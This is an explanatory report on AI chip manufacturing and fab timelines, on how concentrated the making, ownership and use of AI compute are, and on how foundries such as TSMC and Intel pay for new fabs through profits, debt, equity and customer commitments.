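# Who pays for AI chip factories, and who controls the supply of computing power

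## How AI chips are made and why new factories take years

Training a large AI model and then answering its users' requests require thousands of processors working in parallel in data centres. Most of the computation runs on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The industry calls the computing capacity of these chips "compute" and often measures it by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

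Very few companies can make accelerators. Their factories cost tens of billions of dollars each and take years to finish. Chipmakers, their customers and governments share the cost, and they have to commit the money long before anyone knows how much compute the world will want. They expect something in return, but how much control their money can buy depends a good deal on how the chips are made.

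### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the circuits and writes the software for its accelerators, including Rubin, which it is bringing into volume production in 2026, but it owns no chip factory. Google, Amazon, AMD and Meta also design accelerators and leave the manufacturing to others. Each design has to suit a particular manufacturing process. C.C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that customers need two to three years to master a new process. He also said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that changing manufacturers is not easy. A design firm therefore cannot quickly move its order elsewhere when the queue grows.

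Nvidia sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC is the foundry for Rubin, and Samsung and Intel are its only rivals in making chips this advanced. A foundry's factories, or fabs, build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, though the labels no longer measure any part of the chip. The most advanced generations in production, N3 and N2 at TSMC, are called the leading edge. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that the main accelerator families are all moving to N3 in 2026. As a result, Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which design competing chips, are queuing for the same production lines.

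Inside the fab, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern from a mask, a kind of stencil, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern or deposit material, and then the wafer returns for the next layer. This cycle repeats dozens of times. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells production machines that use it. EUV layers are expensive. According to Chiam and colleagues, the first version of TSMC's N3 process cost too much for the improvement it offered, and customers adopted N3 more widely only when TSMC offered a variant with far fewer EUV layers.

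The next steps in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) are cutting the wafer into individual pieces, called dies, and testing them. A working processor die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because standard memory cannot supply data fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking memory dies eight or twelve high, and the stack sits beside the processor. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as standard memory. A memory maker therefore gives up about three bits of standard memory for each bit of HBM. Rubin carries 50% more HBM than the original version of Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation.

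Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into a working accelerator. TSMC's main version, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a thin connecting layer. Packaging specialists such as Amkor and ASE can do some of this work, and Intel sells a rival method. The location of packaging plants matters as well as their capacity. In early 2026, chips from TSMC's Arizona fab still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

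Observers disagree about how much packaging limits accelerator production. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought the CoWoS shortage was easing and that N3 wafers had become the tighter limit. In July Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. Wei has better access to the facts, but the two accounts are more compatible than they seem, since TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make. An accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, so extra capacity for one helps little if another is in short supply.

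Finally, the accelerator goes into a rack with general-purpose processors and network switches, many of which are now made on N3 lines too. The main buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre owners, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They use part of the compute themselves and rent out the rest. Most of them are formally customers of TSMC's customers, but by January 2026 they were asking TSMC directly for capacity.

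### Why a new fab takes years

Making more wafers first requires a building. A speck of dust can ruin a leading-edge circuit, so manufacturers make chips in cleanrooms, which are halls with filtered air and closely controlled temperature and humidity. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC could not simply add N3 capacity in 2026 because it had no cleanroom space for more machines.

Equipment comes next. TSMC works with its toolmakers far in advance, and in July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, foresaw no bottlenecks. By October Huang was describing equipment supply as tight, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of that month's earnings call. Skilled labour can also run short. In July 2023 TSMC postponed mass production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it lacked workers with the expertise to install equipment, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.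 (In the end, by TSMC's own account, high-volume production there began in the last quarter of 2024.)

Even a fully equipped fab starts slowly. Many of the first dies fail, so engineers trace the defects and adjust the process to raise the yield, the share of dies that work. They also gradually bring the machines up to full output. The industry calls this period the ramp. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts".

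TSMC's N2 process entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025, then brought in 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. That was a fast ramp by TSMC's standards. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five N2 fabs were due to start ramping during 2026 and that yields were improving faster than they had on N3. A new generation takes longer because the foundry has to develop the process before it can start production. Wei puts the full span for A14, the successor to N2, at five to seven years.

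Spending on chip factories therefore takes years to increase output. In January 2026, TSMC planned capital expenditure (spending on long-lived buildings and equipment) of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year, and in July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. Wei told analysts in January that the planned spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and "a little bit" in 2027. Most of the added supply arrives in 2028 and 2029. Lower spending takes just as long to affect supply. TSMC's capital expenditure fell in both 2023 and 2024, as Stratechery points out, and the company entered the 2026 shortage with the fabs those budgets had paid for.

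A foundry therefore has fabs at every stage at any given time. In Arizona, a third fab will start receiving its equipment in September 2027, and site preparation has begun for a fourth, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The table adds the dates TSMC gave in its 2026 earnings calls, with those from the October call taken from 张's report.

| TSMC fab | Stage in autumn 2026 | Volume production |
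|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | In operation | Since late 2024 |
| Tainan, Taiwan, new N3 fab | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second (N3) | Building complete, equipment going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional N3 fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second (N3) | In progress | 2028 |

The additional Tainan fab looks like an exception to Wei's rule, since it would start production 15 to 20 months after its announcement. But TSMC already runs many fabs in Tainan, and planning can begin well before an announcement, so this schedule is a poor guide to how quickly a newcomer could build a fab. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 for production in 2026 and now expects to start in the third quarter of 2027, almost five years after the announcement. Micron's first planned memory fab in Clay, New York, has slipped from 2028 to the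 third quarter of 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Until new fabs open, TSMC can only get more out of the ones it has. It converts equipment from the older N5 generation to N3 and moves some production steps to other fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 utilisation, the share of nominal capacity in use, to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026. Even so, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on the October call.

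### What one fab costs

A fab's cost is hard to judge without knowing its capacity. The best figure that includes both is an estimate from the consulting firm IBS, reported in Morphy's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. IBS estimated that a 2-nanometre fab able to start 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion, $8 billion more than a 3-nanometre fab. That is $560 million for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. The estimate predates 2026, and costs have been rising. TSMC said in January that equipment was becoming more expensive, that N2 capacity cost substantially more per 1,000 wafers than N3, and that A14 would cost even more.

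Chiam and colleagues calculate that about 109,000 N3 wafers, a quarter of what smartphone makers were due to receive in 2026, would be enough for roughly 700,000 Rubin accelerators. At that rate, an N3 fab making 50,000 wafers a month could supply nearly four million accelerators in a year, if there were enough memory and packaging for them.

The newest cost estimate is for a fab that TSMC may build in Brazos County, Texas. In a November 2026 filing for local tax breaks, the company put the cost at $22.6 billion, including $14 billion (about 60%) for tools and equipment, according to Downing (2026), *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. Construction would run from 2027 to 2031, according to WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026). At the IBS rate, $22.6 billion would pay for capacity of roughly 40,000 wafers a month, and probably less at today's equipment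 prices. TSMC has budgeted most of the equipment spending for 2030, the year before production starts, which leaves it some room to change its plans after putting up the building.

Other figures are similar. In July TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei expected to cover "four or more" fabs, including packaging plants, at an average of at most $25 billion each. Elon Musk's planned Terafab in Texas would cost $55 billion, which Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, compares with the usual estimate of $20 billion for a leading-edge fab. The difference may be partly due to Terafab's size, so the two totals alone do not show that its wafers would cost more to produce.

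### Whether to build, who pays, who gets the output

A foundry has to decide whether to build a fab years before it opens. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital expenditure, as Stratechery stresses, and they do not fall when orders do. The possibility that a fab will open without the expected orders is called demand risk. Wei admitted in January that he was "very nervous" about it, and TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure that its chips will not end up in storage. It does not take customers' forecasts at face value either. Wei said in July that each customer tells the truth about its own needs, but that their forecasts do not add up to an accurate total.

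The next decision is who pays for the factory. TSMC can finance a great deal itself. In 2025 its operations generated 2.3 trillion Taiwan dollars in cash, and its capital expenditure was 1.3 trillion. Few other chipmakers can do this. Customers can pay in advance or promise to buy, and governments can offer grants, loans or tax credits, usually with conditions.

When there is too little output for everyone, TSMC has to decide who gets it. The company said in April that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers", but Chiam and colleagues call it a kingmaker. In their model, AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, largely displacing chips for phones and personal computers. TSMC may well treat individual customers evenly, but Wei said in July that it was working with them to allocate wafers among the different types of processor. The hyperscalers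 face a similar choice once the chips reach their data centres. Marciniak (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a company that owns a global cloud platform can reserve scarce processors for itself, while newer AI firms often depend on renting from it.

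## What it means for compute supply to be concentrated

Concentrated compute supply can mean that few companies make the chips, few countries host the factories, few companies own the finished chips, or few use them. These do not always occur together. Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, uses processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, owns the chips, and the research group Epoch AI, in *Colossus 2*, lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among their users. New investment affects each kind of concentration differently. For example, a TSMC fab in Texas would spread production over more countries but leave it with the same company.

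### One number for each market

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. Because the shares are squared, the largest firms account for most of the score. A firm with 90% of the market contributes 8,100. A single rival with the other 10% would add 100, while ten rivals with 1% each would add a total of 10.

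Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. An index of 8,100 is equivalent to about 1.2 firms. In 2023, US competition agencies lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800. A single firm with a 43% share is enough to put a market above that threshold.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each step in the supply of AI, with values as of July 2026. The last column of the table gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce each score.

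| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

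The supply chain becomes more concentrated from AI models back to chip factories and their equipment. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI is mostly about model developers, who are the least concentrated part of the chain.

Akimitsu also scores the minerals that chips and data centres need, but by country. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, which gives an index of 9,804. This is not comparable with ASML's 10,000, because a country's score does not measure how many firms compete inside it. The choice of unit can change the index greatly. The index for releases of leading AI models was around 490 in 2025 when counted by developer. It had reached about 5,539 by July 2026 when counted by the developers' nationality (on only 23 models), because American and Chinese organisations release nearly all of them.

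No single bloc of countries leads at every step of the AI supply chain. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate a group they call the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy. They rate the two as level in AI models.

### How far to trust the shares

Akimitsu publishes the data and code, and labels each figure as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but the shares are harder to check because most come from market research firms: Synergy for cloud, Counterpoint for memory and TrendForce for packaging. Official statistics support only the mineral production figures.

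The figure for model use is the least reliable. It comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. It excludes people who use ChatGPT directly, though OpenAI serves around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Developers who use a router are probably also the most willing to switch models. The index of 1,150 may describe them well, but it could be much higher for all AI use.

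Memory shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would give a score of exactly 4,174. Counterpoint may have the split somewhat wrong, but a market with only three suppliers cannot score below 3,333, so the figure is more reliable than it looks. The lithography score doesn't depend on market-share estimates, because ASML is the only maker of EUV machines.

Packaging's score of 8,100 is the square of TSMC's 90% share, because Akimitsu leaves out the squares of small suppliers that a source lumps together. The score is therefore a lower bound if the 90% is right. However, Akimitsu's table defines the market as CoWoS, which is TSMC's own process, and a broader definition would include Intel's rival method. If TSMC had 80% of this broader market, its share would contribute 6,400 to the score. Its share would have to fall below 65% before packaging could score lower than memory, so the conclusion that packaging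 is highly concentrated does not depend on the exact share.

A more serious gap is that Akimitsu has no index for leading-edge chipmaking, the step that new fabs would expand. The paper reports only a country's share, 92% for Taiwan. That figure traces back to a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published before TSMC's first Arizona fab opened.

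Akimitsu reports that one firm, presumably Nvidia, supplies about 86% of accelerators. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own TPUs made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would leave only about 80% for all other designers combined. The two figures probably measure different things, since a share of accelerator sales can miss chips that Google orders for its own use.

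### Whether a high index means market power

A high concentration index does not prove that a firm can raise its prices. Akimitsu reviews several economists' warnings about this. Carl Shapiro argues that a firm can gain share by being more efficient, and that an industry-wide figure may not match any market in which buyers actually choose. Steven Berry and colleagues object to inferring market power from concentration at all and want each industry studied separately. Market boundaries also affect the measured trend. Several studies of broad American industries found rising concentration, but when Lanier Benkard and colleagues defined markets narrowly by product, the median index fell between 1994 and 2019.

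Akimitsu replies that the boundaries are clear in this case because an AI chip needs each step and buyers have few or no ready substitutes for it. This is convincing for EUV machines and for TSMC, whose customers cannot quickly move their designs to another foundry. It is less convincing for high-bandwidth memory, which has three makers, or for packaging, where other companies can do some of the work.

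Even where there are no substitutes, the reply does not answer Shapiro's point about efficiency. TSMC may have most of the packaging market because it does the job best. Akimitsu accepts that the paper measures production, not market power, and that easy entry or a powerful buyer can hold prices down. Entry into chipmaking is not easy, but Nvidia and Google are powerful buyers.

The evidence shows that chipmakers depend on ASML, whether or not it won its position by merit. If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, chipmakers could not replace them. The index does not measure what a dominant supplier can do to the companies that depend on it.

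### Paying more or going without

Dependence can hurt a buyer through a higher price or through the loss of the input. Akimitsu separates the two with a standard result from the theory of costs. Suppose a product costs C to make and uses a quantity x of some input at a price p. The input's share of the cost is then

θ = p × x / C

and a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. If an input makes up 0.1% of the cost and its price triples, the product becomes only 0.2% more expensive. But if the input is essential and unavailable, the manufacturer cannot make the product at any price.

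Gallium is Akimitsu's main example. China required licences for gallium exports from 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that the price rise hardly mattered to chipmakers, but running out of it would have. Akimitsu concludes that losing an input is a greater danger at a bottleneck than paying more for it.

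This is a good argument about minerals, but Akimitsu's abstract applies it to upstream inputs in general, and it is weaker for inputs closer to the data centre. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. If server prices doubled and nothing else changed, the total would rise by 60%. Shortages do raise prices. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even lithography costs enough to matter, as customers' reluctance to adopt the first version of N3 showed.

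Losing an essential input is worse than paying more for it. Akimitsu points to a 2016 study by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, especially when the input was specialised and hard to replace. The loss of supply can also be partial, as when TSMC delivers fewer wafers than a chip designer ordered. The HHI is a poor guide to this risk because it measures suppliers' market shares but not their spare capacity. A second supplier lowers the index, but it helps in a shortage only if it has spare capacity.

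### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to roughly five million H100s. Its TPUs accounted for almost four million of that total.

These are estimates because chip sellers do not publish full lists of their customers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this revenue among the hyperscalers using analysts' figures, then checks the result against the companies' capital spending. It converts each chip into H100 equivalents based on its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which leaves out differences in memory and software. In an earlier release, Epoch AI estimated the five companies' share at about two-thirds, so differences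 of a few percentage points are not very meaningful.

Ownership is also a loose term here. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, even if one AI developer uses them all. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and lenders may hold a claim on the equipment.

Chip ownership sounds much more concentrated than cloud computing mostly because the five companies' 71% share and Akimitsu's HHI score of 1,410 are different statistics. The three largest cloud companies have 63% of their market, which sounds just as concentrated as the ownership figure. The HHI for chip ownership would be low. Google's quarter contributes 625 points, and the other four companies would add 529 if they split their 46% evenly, for a total of about 1,150. No other split would bring the index up to 1,800, as long as every owner outside the five is smaller than each of them.

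The two figures also measure different things. Synergy's cloud figure is one year's revenue from renting out computing of many kinds, including ordinary storage and web hosting. Epoch AI counts the AI chips that companies have accumulated, whether or not they rent them out. Meta has no cloud business and so no share of the cloud market, yet it owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. The chips Google uses for its own search and advertising do not bring in cloud revenue either.

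Even when the index is low, a company that needs a great deal of compute can still have few possible suppliers. The 1,800 line is used to judge mergers and doesn't reflect how much one customer wants to buy. A start-up looking for a few hundred GPUs has many possible suppliers, but a developer that needed the equivalent of a million H100s at the end of 2025 was looking for 5% of all the AI compute sold in recent years, and only a handful of companies owned that much.

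The shares also go out of date quickly. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, chips added during 2026 would make up about 70% of the total by the end of the year. The 2025 figures don't include those chips, which may be going to different companies.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's September 2026 release estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and serving users in December 2025. The last column of the table lists the main owners of the chips, including CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI.

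| Developer | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

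The compute estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to rank the two with confidence. The estimate for OpenAI is firmer because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI has to guess how much of Google's compute goes to DeepMind and how much of Meta's goes to its laboratory. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using Google's Gemini models.

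The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it took six months, about 12 million were running and the developers used roughly half. The rest went to smaller AI developers, cloud customers and uses such as choosing posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

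Use was therefore less concentrated than ownership at the end of 2025, but this may not last. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and both kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would have about 80% within five years, according to Epoch AI's May essay. The calculation, which Epoch AI calls naive, assumes that suppliers could keep tripling the total every year.

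Users can also rent compute instead of owning it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, an older data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic decides what runs on the chips while the contract lasts, but SpaceX still owns them and can look for another customer afterwards.

### The gap between the United States and China

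Comparisons between countries can also differ because some count computing power by location and others by ownership. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. This estimate excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

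ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include both. It estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or about 14% of the world total, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chips rented abroad are the largest part, at about 1.03 million. Chinese-designed chips provide 0.90 million, legal imports 0.46 million and smuggled chips 0.45 million. The amounts for rented and smuggled chips are very uncertain. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what China's AI models would need, also came to about 2.8 million, but its margin of error was wide too.

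Published ratios differ partly because they count different things. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts US compute at nine times China's, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at roughly seven times. ChinaTalk, which includes chips China rents from foreign owners in China's total, puts the rest of the world's compute at about six times China's. The gap in production is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower.

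In November 2026 Epoch AI published *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, estimated from these how much power the computers could draw, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s was in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. In late November Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100 equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

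Comparing the largest sites is a rough way to compare countries, since China could spread its chips over many smaller ones. Cottier and Bye searched for Chinese sites larger than Horinger and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects modest growth at the site, to 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

Chips seem to be scarcer than electricity or buildings. Huawei's main AI processor is the Ascend 910C, and by August 2026 the Horinger data centre had taken about 11% of all the 910Cs that had become available for use. A few more data centres of that size would have used much of Huawei's output, and US export controls limit how quickly Huawei can make more.

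## How chipmakers and their customers pay for new factories

How a chipmaker raises money for a new fab determines who absorbs the loss if the orders that justified building it do not arrive. It also determines how much control the funders have over the factory and its output.

### What an idle fab costs

The IBS estimate of $28 billion was for a fab that can start 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. Suppose the owner spreads this cost evenly over five years, so that each year's output has to cover $5.6 billion. The fab cost per wafer is then

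cost per wafer = $5.6 billion / (600,000 × utilisation)

This comes to about $9,300 when the fab is full and $15,600 at 60% utilisation, excluding materials, labour and electricity. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each wafer sells for $12,000 more than those inputs cost.

| Utilisation | Wafers a year | Fab cost per wafer | Yearly profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600,000 | $9,300 | $1.6 billion profit |
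| 80% | 480,000 | $11,700 | $0.2 billion profit |
| 60% | 360,000 | $15,600 | $1.3 billion loss |
| 40% | 240,000 | $23,300 | $2.7 billion loss |

On these assumptions, the owner breaks even at 78% utilisation. A real slump would probably be worse, because prices tend to fall along with orders. If the price fell from $12,000 to $9,000, the owner would lose money even at full utilisation.

Five years is a reasonable life for equipment but a short one for a building. In TSMC's Texas filing, about 40% of the cost was for things other than tools. If the owner spread that part over 20 years, the fab cost per wafer would be about $6,500 at full output and $10,900 at 60%. Whatever period the owner chooses, running at 60% raises the fab cost per wafer by two-thirds compared with full output. The example leaves out investors' expected return. A 10% return on $28 billion would add $2.8 billion in the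 first year, or $4,700 a wafer at full output.

A fab's owner cannot recover the money spent building it by closing it. It does better to keep selling wafers at any price above the cost of materials, labour and electricity, even if it never earns back the cost of the factory. Its competitors have the same incentive, so a glut of chips can push prices down a long way.

Late orders may not recoup the investment in a factory, since many customers will have moved on to a newer generation of chips. TSMC's N3 generation is an encouraging exception. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a generation once it reaches its target, but it is building more N3 fabs several years after production began.

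### TSMC pays from its own profits

TSMC finances most of its expansion from retained profits. In the second and third quarters of 2026, its operations generated about NT$1.7 trillion in cash, according to TSMC's July earnings call and 张's report on the October one. TSMC spent NT$939 billion of this, or 55%, on capital expenditure and paid NT$312 billion in dividends. At the end of September it held $126 billion in cash and securities, about twice its capital budget for the year.

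If demand fails, TSMC's shareholders bear the loss. They could easily absorb the cost of one empty $28 billion fab, which would be $1.4 billion a quarter, or about 5% of TSMC's operating profit in the third quarter. But the company had nearly 20 plants under construction in October. If each cost $28 billion and stood empty, together they would wipe out that profit. That is unlikely, and some of the plants are for packaging, but the calculation helps to explain why a company with so much cash still worries about demand.

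TSMC pays for its own fabs, so its management and board keep control of what it builds. It plans capacity with its customers and with the cloud companies that buy from them, which gives these companies influence but no right to decide. Customers help fund the fabs through the high prices they pay for chips, but those prices don't entitle them to future wafers. In the third quarter, TSMC kept about $66 of every $100 in sales after manufacturing costs, and much of that money goes into new fabs.

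### Spending, approvals and plans

Reports on TSMC's investment use several very different totals because they cover different periods. The company's 2026 budget is the amount it expects to pay out that year. Its board approves projects whose costs fall over several years, and its Arizona announcements describe a longer plan.

| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital budget for 2026 | $60–64 billion | Payments during the year |
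| Board approvals in 2026 | about $146.6 billion | Permission to spend over several years |
| Arizona plan | $265 billion | All announced investment there, with no fixed schedule |

TSMC's board approved capital spending in February, May, August and November. The November approval was for $40.9 billion, 2.7 times the amount approved in November 2025, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). Almost half was for advanced manufacturing equipment, and about $6 billion was for research and recurring equipment budgets in 2027. Because the approvals include money that is also in the annual budgets, adding the two together would count that money twice.

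TSMC can also slow a project down after approving it, and it pays as construction advances and equipment arrives. The $265 billion figure for Arizona is an even weaker commitment. When an analyst asked in July when that capacity would open, Wei replied that the schedule "will depend on the market situation".

In October, TSMC kept its capital spending forecast at $60 billion to $64 billion while raising its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The company would not give a capital spending figure for 2027. Analysts expected $75 billion on average, with Goldman Sachs forecasting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

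TSMC could clearly have afforded a larger budget in 2026. Between the second and third quarters its cash from operations rose from NT$783 billion to NT$920 billion, while its capital expenditure fell from $15.7 billion to $13.8 billion. The supply of equipment is a more likely limit. ASML sold 113 new lithography machines in the third quarter, up from 86 in the second, but still expected to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Keeps 2026 Spending Plan at Up to $64 Billion* (2026). TSMC may also be cautious, as it seems to have been when it cut its spending in 2023 and 2024. In either case, a customer offering TSMC more cash would not get many more wafers in the near term. Offering to take on some of the risk that demand falls short might have more effect on what TSMC builds for the end of the decade.

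### Borrowing

Chipmakers can also borrow from investors by selling bonds, though TSMC borrows little for its size. In February TSMC (2026) authorised up to NT$60 billion (about $1.9 billion) of bonds in Taiwan to pay for new capacity or environmental projects, equal to about 3% of the year's capital budget. The bonds are unsecured, so their holders could not seize a particular fab if TSMC failed to pay.

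A bondholder receives interest whether the fab is busy or idle and loses money only if the whole company gets into serious trouble. Shareholders take losses first. In return for this protection, bondholders get no share of the profits and no say in what the company builds. Lenders to a weaker company may ask for more protection, such as a claim on its equipment or a limit on further borrowing.

Debt makes low utilisation riskier. If the owner of the $28 billion fab borrowed half the cost at 6%, it would owe $840 million a year in interest. That adds $1,400 to the cost of each wafer when the fab is full and $2,300 at 60% utilisation, and the owner must also repay the $14 billion it borrowed. A company that used its own profits would report the same loss on the building and equipment, but it would have no lender to pay. TSMC could manage with either kind of funding, but a chipmaker already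 short of cash might have to cancel its next fab to keep up its loan payments.

### Selling shares to customers and investors

New shares bring in money that the company never has to repay. The buyers share in any losses, and existing shareholders end up with a smaller part of the company. Intel, which designs processors and is trying to build a foundry business, raised money this way in 2025. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in August to buy $2 billion of new shares at $23 each. Nvidia agreed in September to buy $5 billion at $23.28. (The US government also became a large shareholder that August.)

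The two private investments total $7 billion, a quarter of the cost of the fab in the example. Nvidia's stake was roughly 4% of Intel, too small to control the company. The two companies also agreed to develop processors together for data centres and personal computers, but Nvidia did not commit to having Intel manufacture its accelerators.

Intel therefore gained cash and a partner, but it still needed customers for its fabs. A firm order from Nvidia would have done more to reduce the risk of weak demand. It would also have been a much bigger commitment for Nvidia, because a chip designer can sell shares far more easily than it can change foundries.

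### Deposits and purchase commitments

Customers can reduce the demand risk more directly by paying in advance. A prepayment works like a loan that the chipmaker repays in wafers, usually by deducting part of the deposit from each bill. In return, the chipmaker reserves capacity for the customer. Depending on the contract, the customer may lose the deposit if it does not place the orders. It can usually claim a refund if the chipmaker fails to deliver.

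Suppose customers put down $5.6 billion, a fifth of the cost of the $28 billion fab, and forfeit it all when their own sales collapse. The owner then has to recover only $22.4 billion, which at 60% utilisation lowers the fab cost from $15,600 a wafer to about $12,400. The owner still loses money if wafers contribute less than that, but its customers have covered part of the loss.

A take-or-pay contract can shift more of the risk to the customer without an upfront payment. The customer agrees to pay for a set number of wafers each year, whether or not it takes them. If customers committed to 360,000 wafers a year at the $12,000 margin per wafer used above, the contracts would cover $4.3 billion of the fab's $5.6 billion annual cost, and the owner would need to sell only another 107,000 wafers to break even. A bank would also be more willing to lend against such a contract than against a sales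 forecast.

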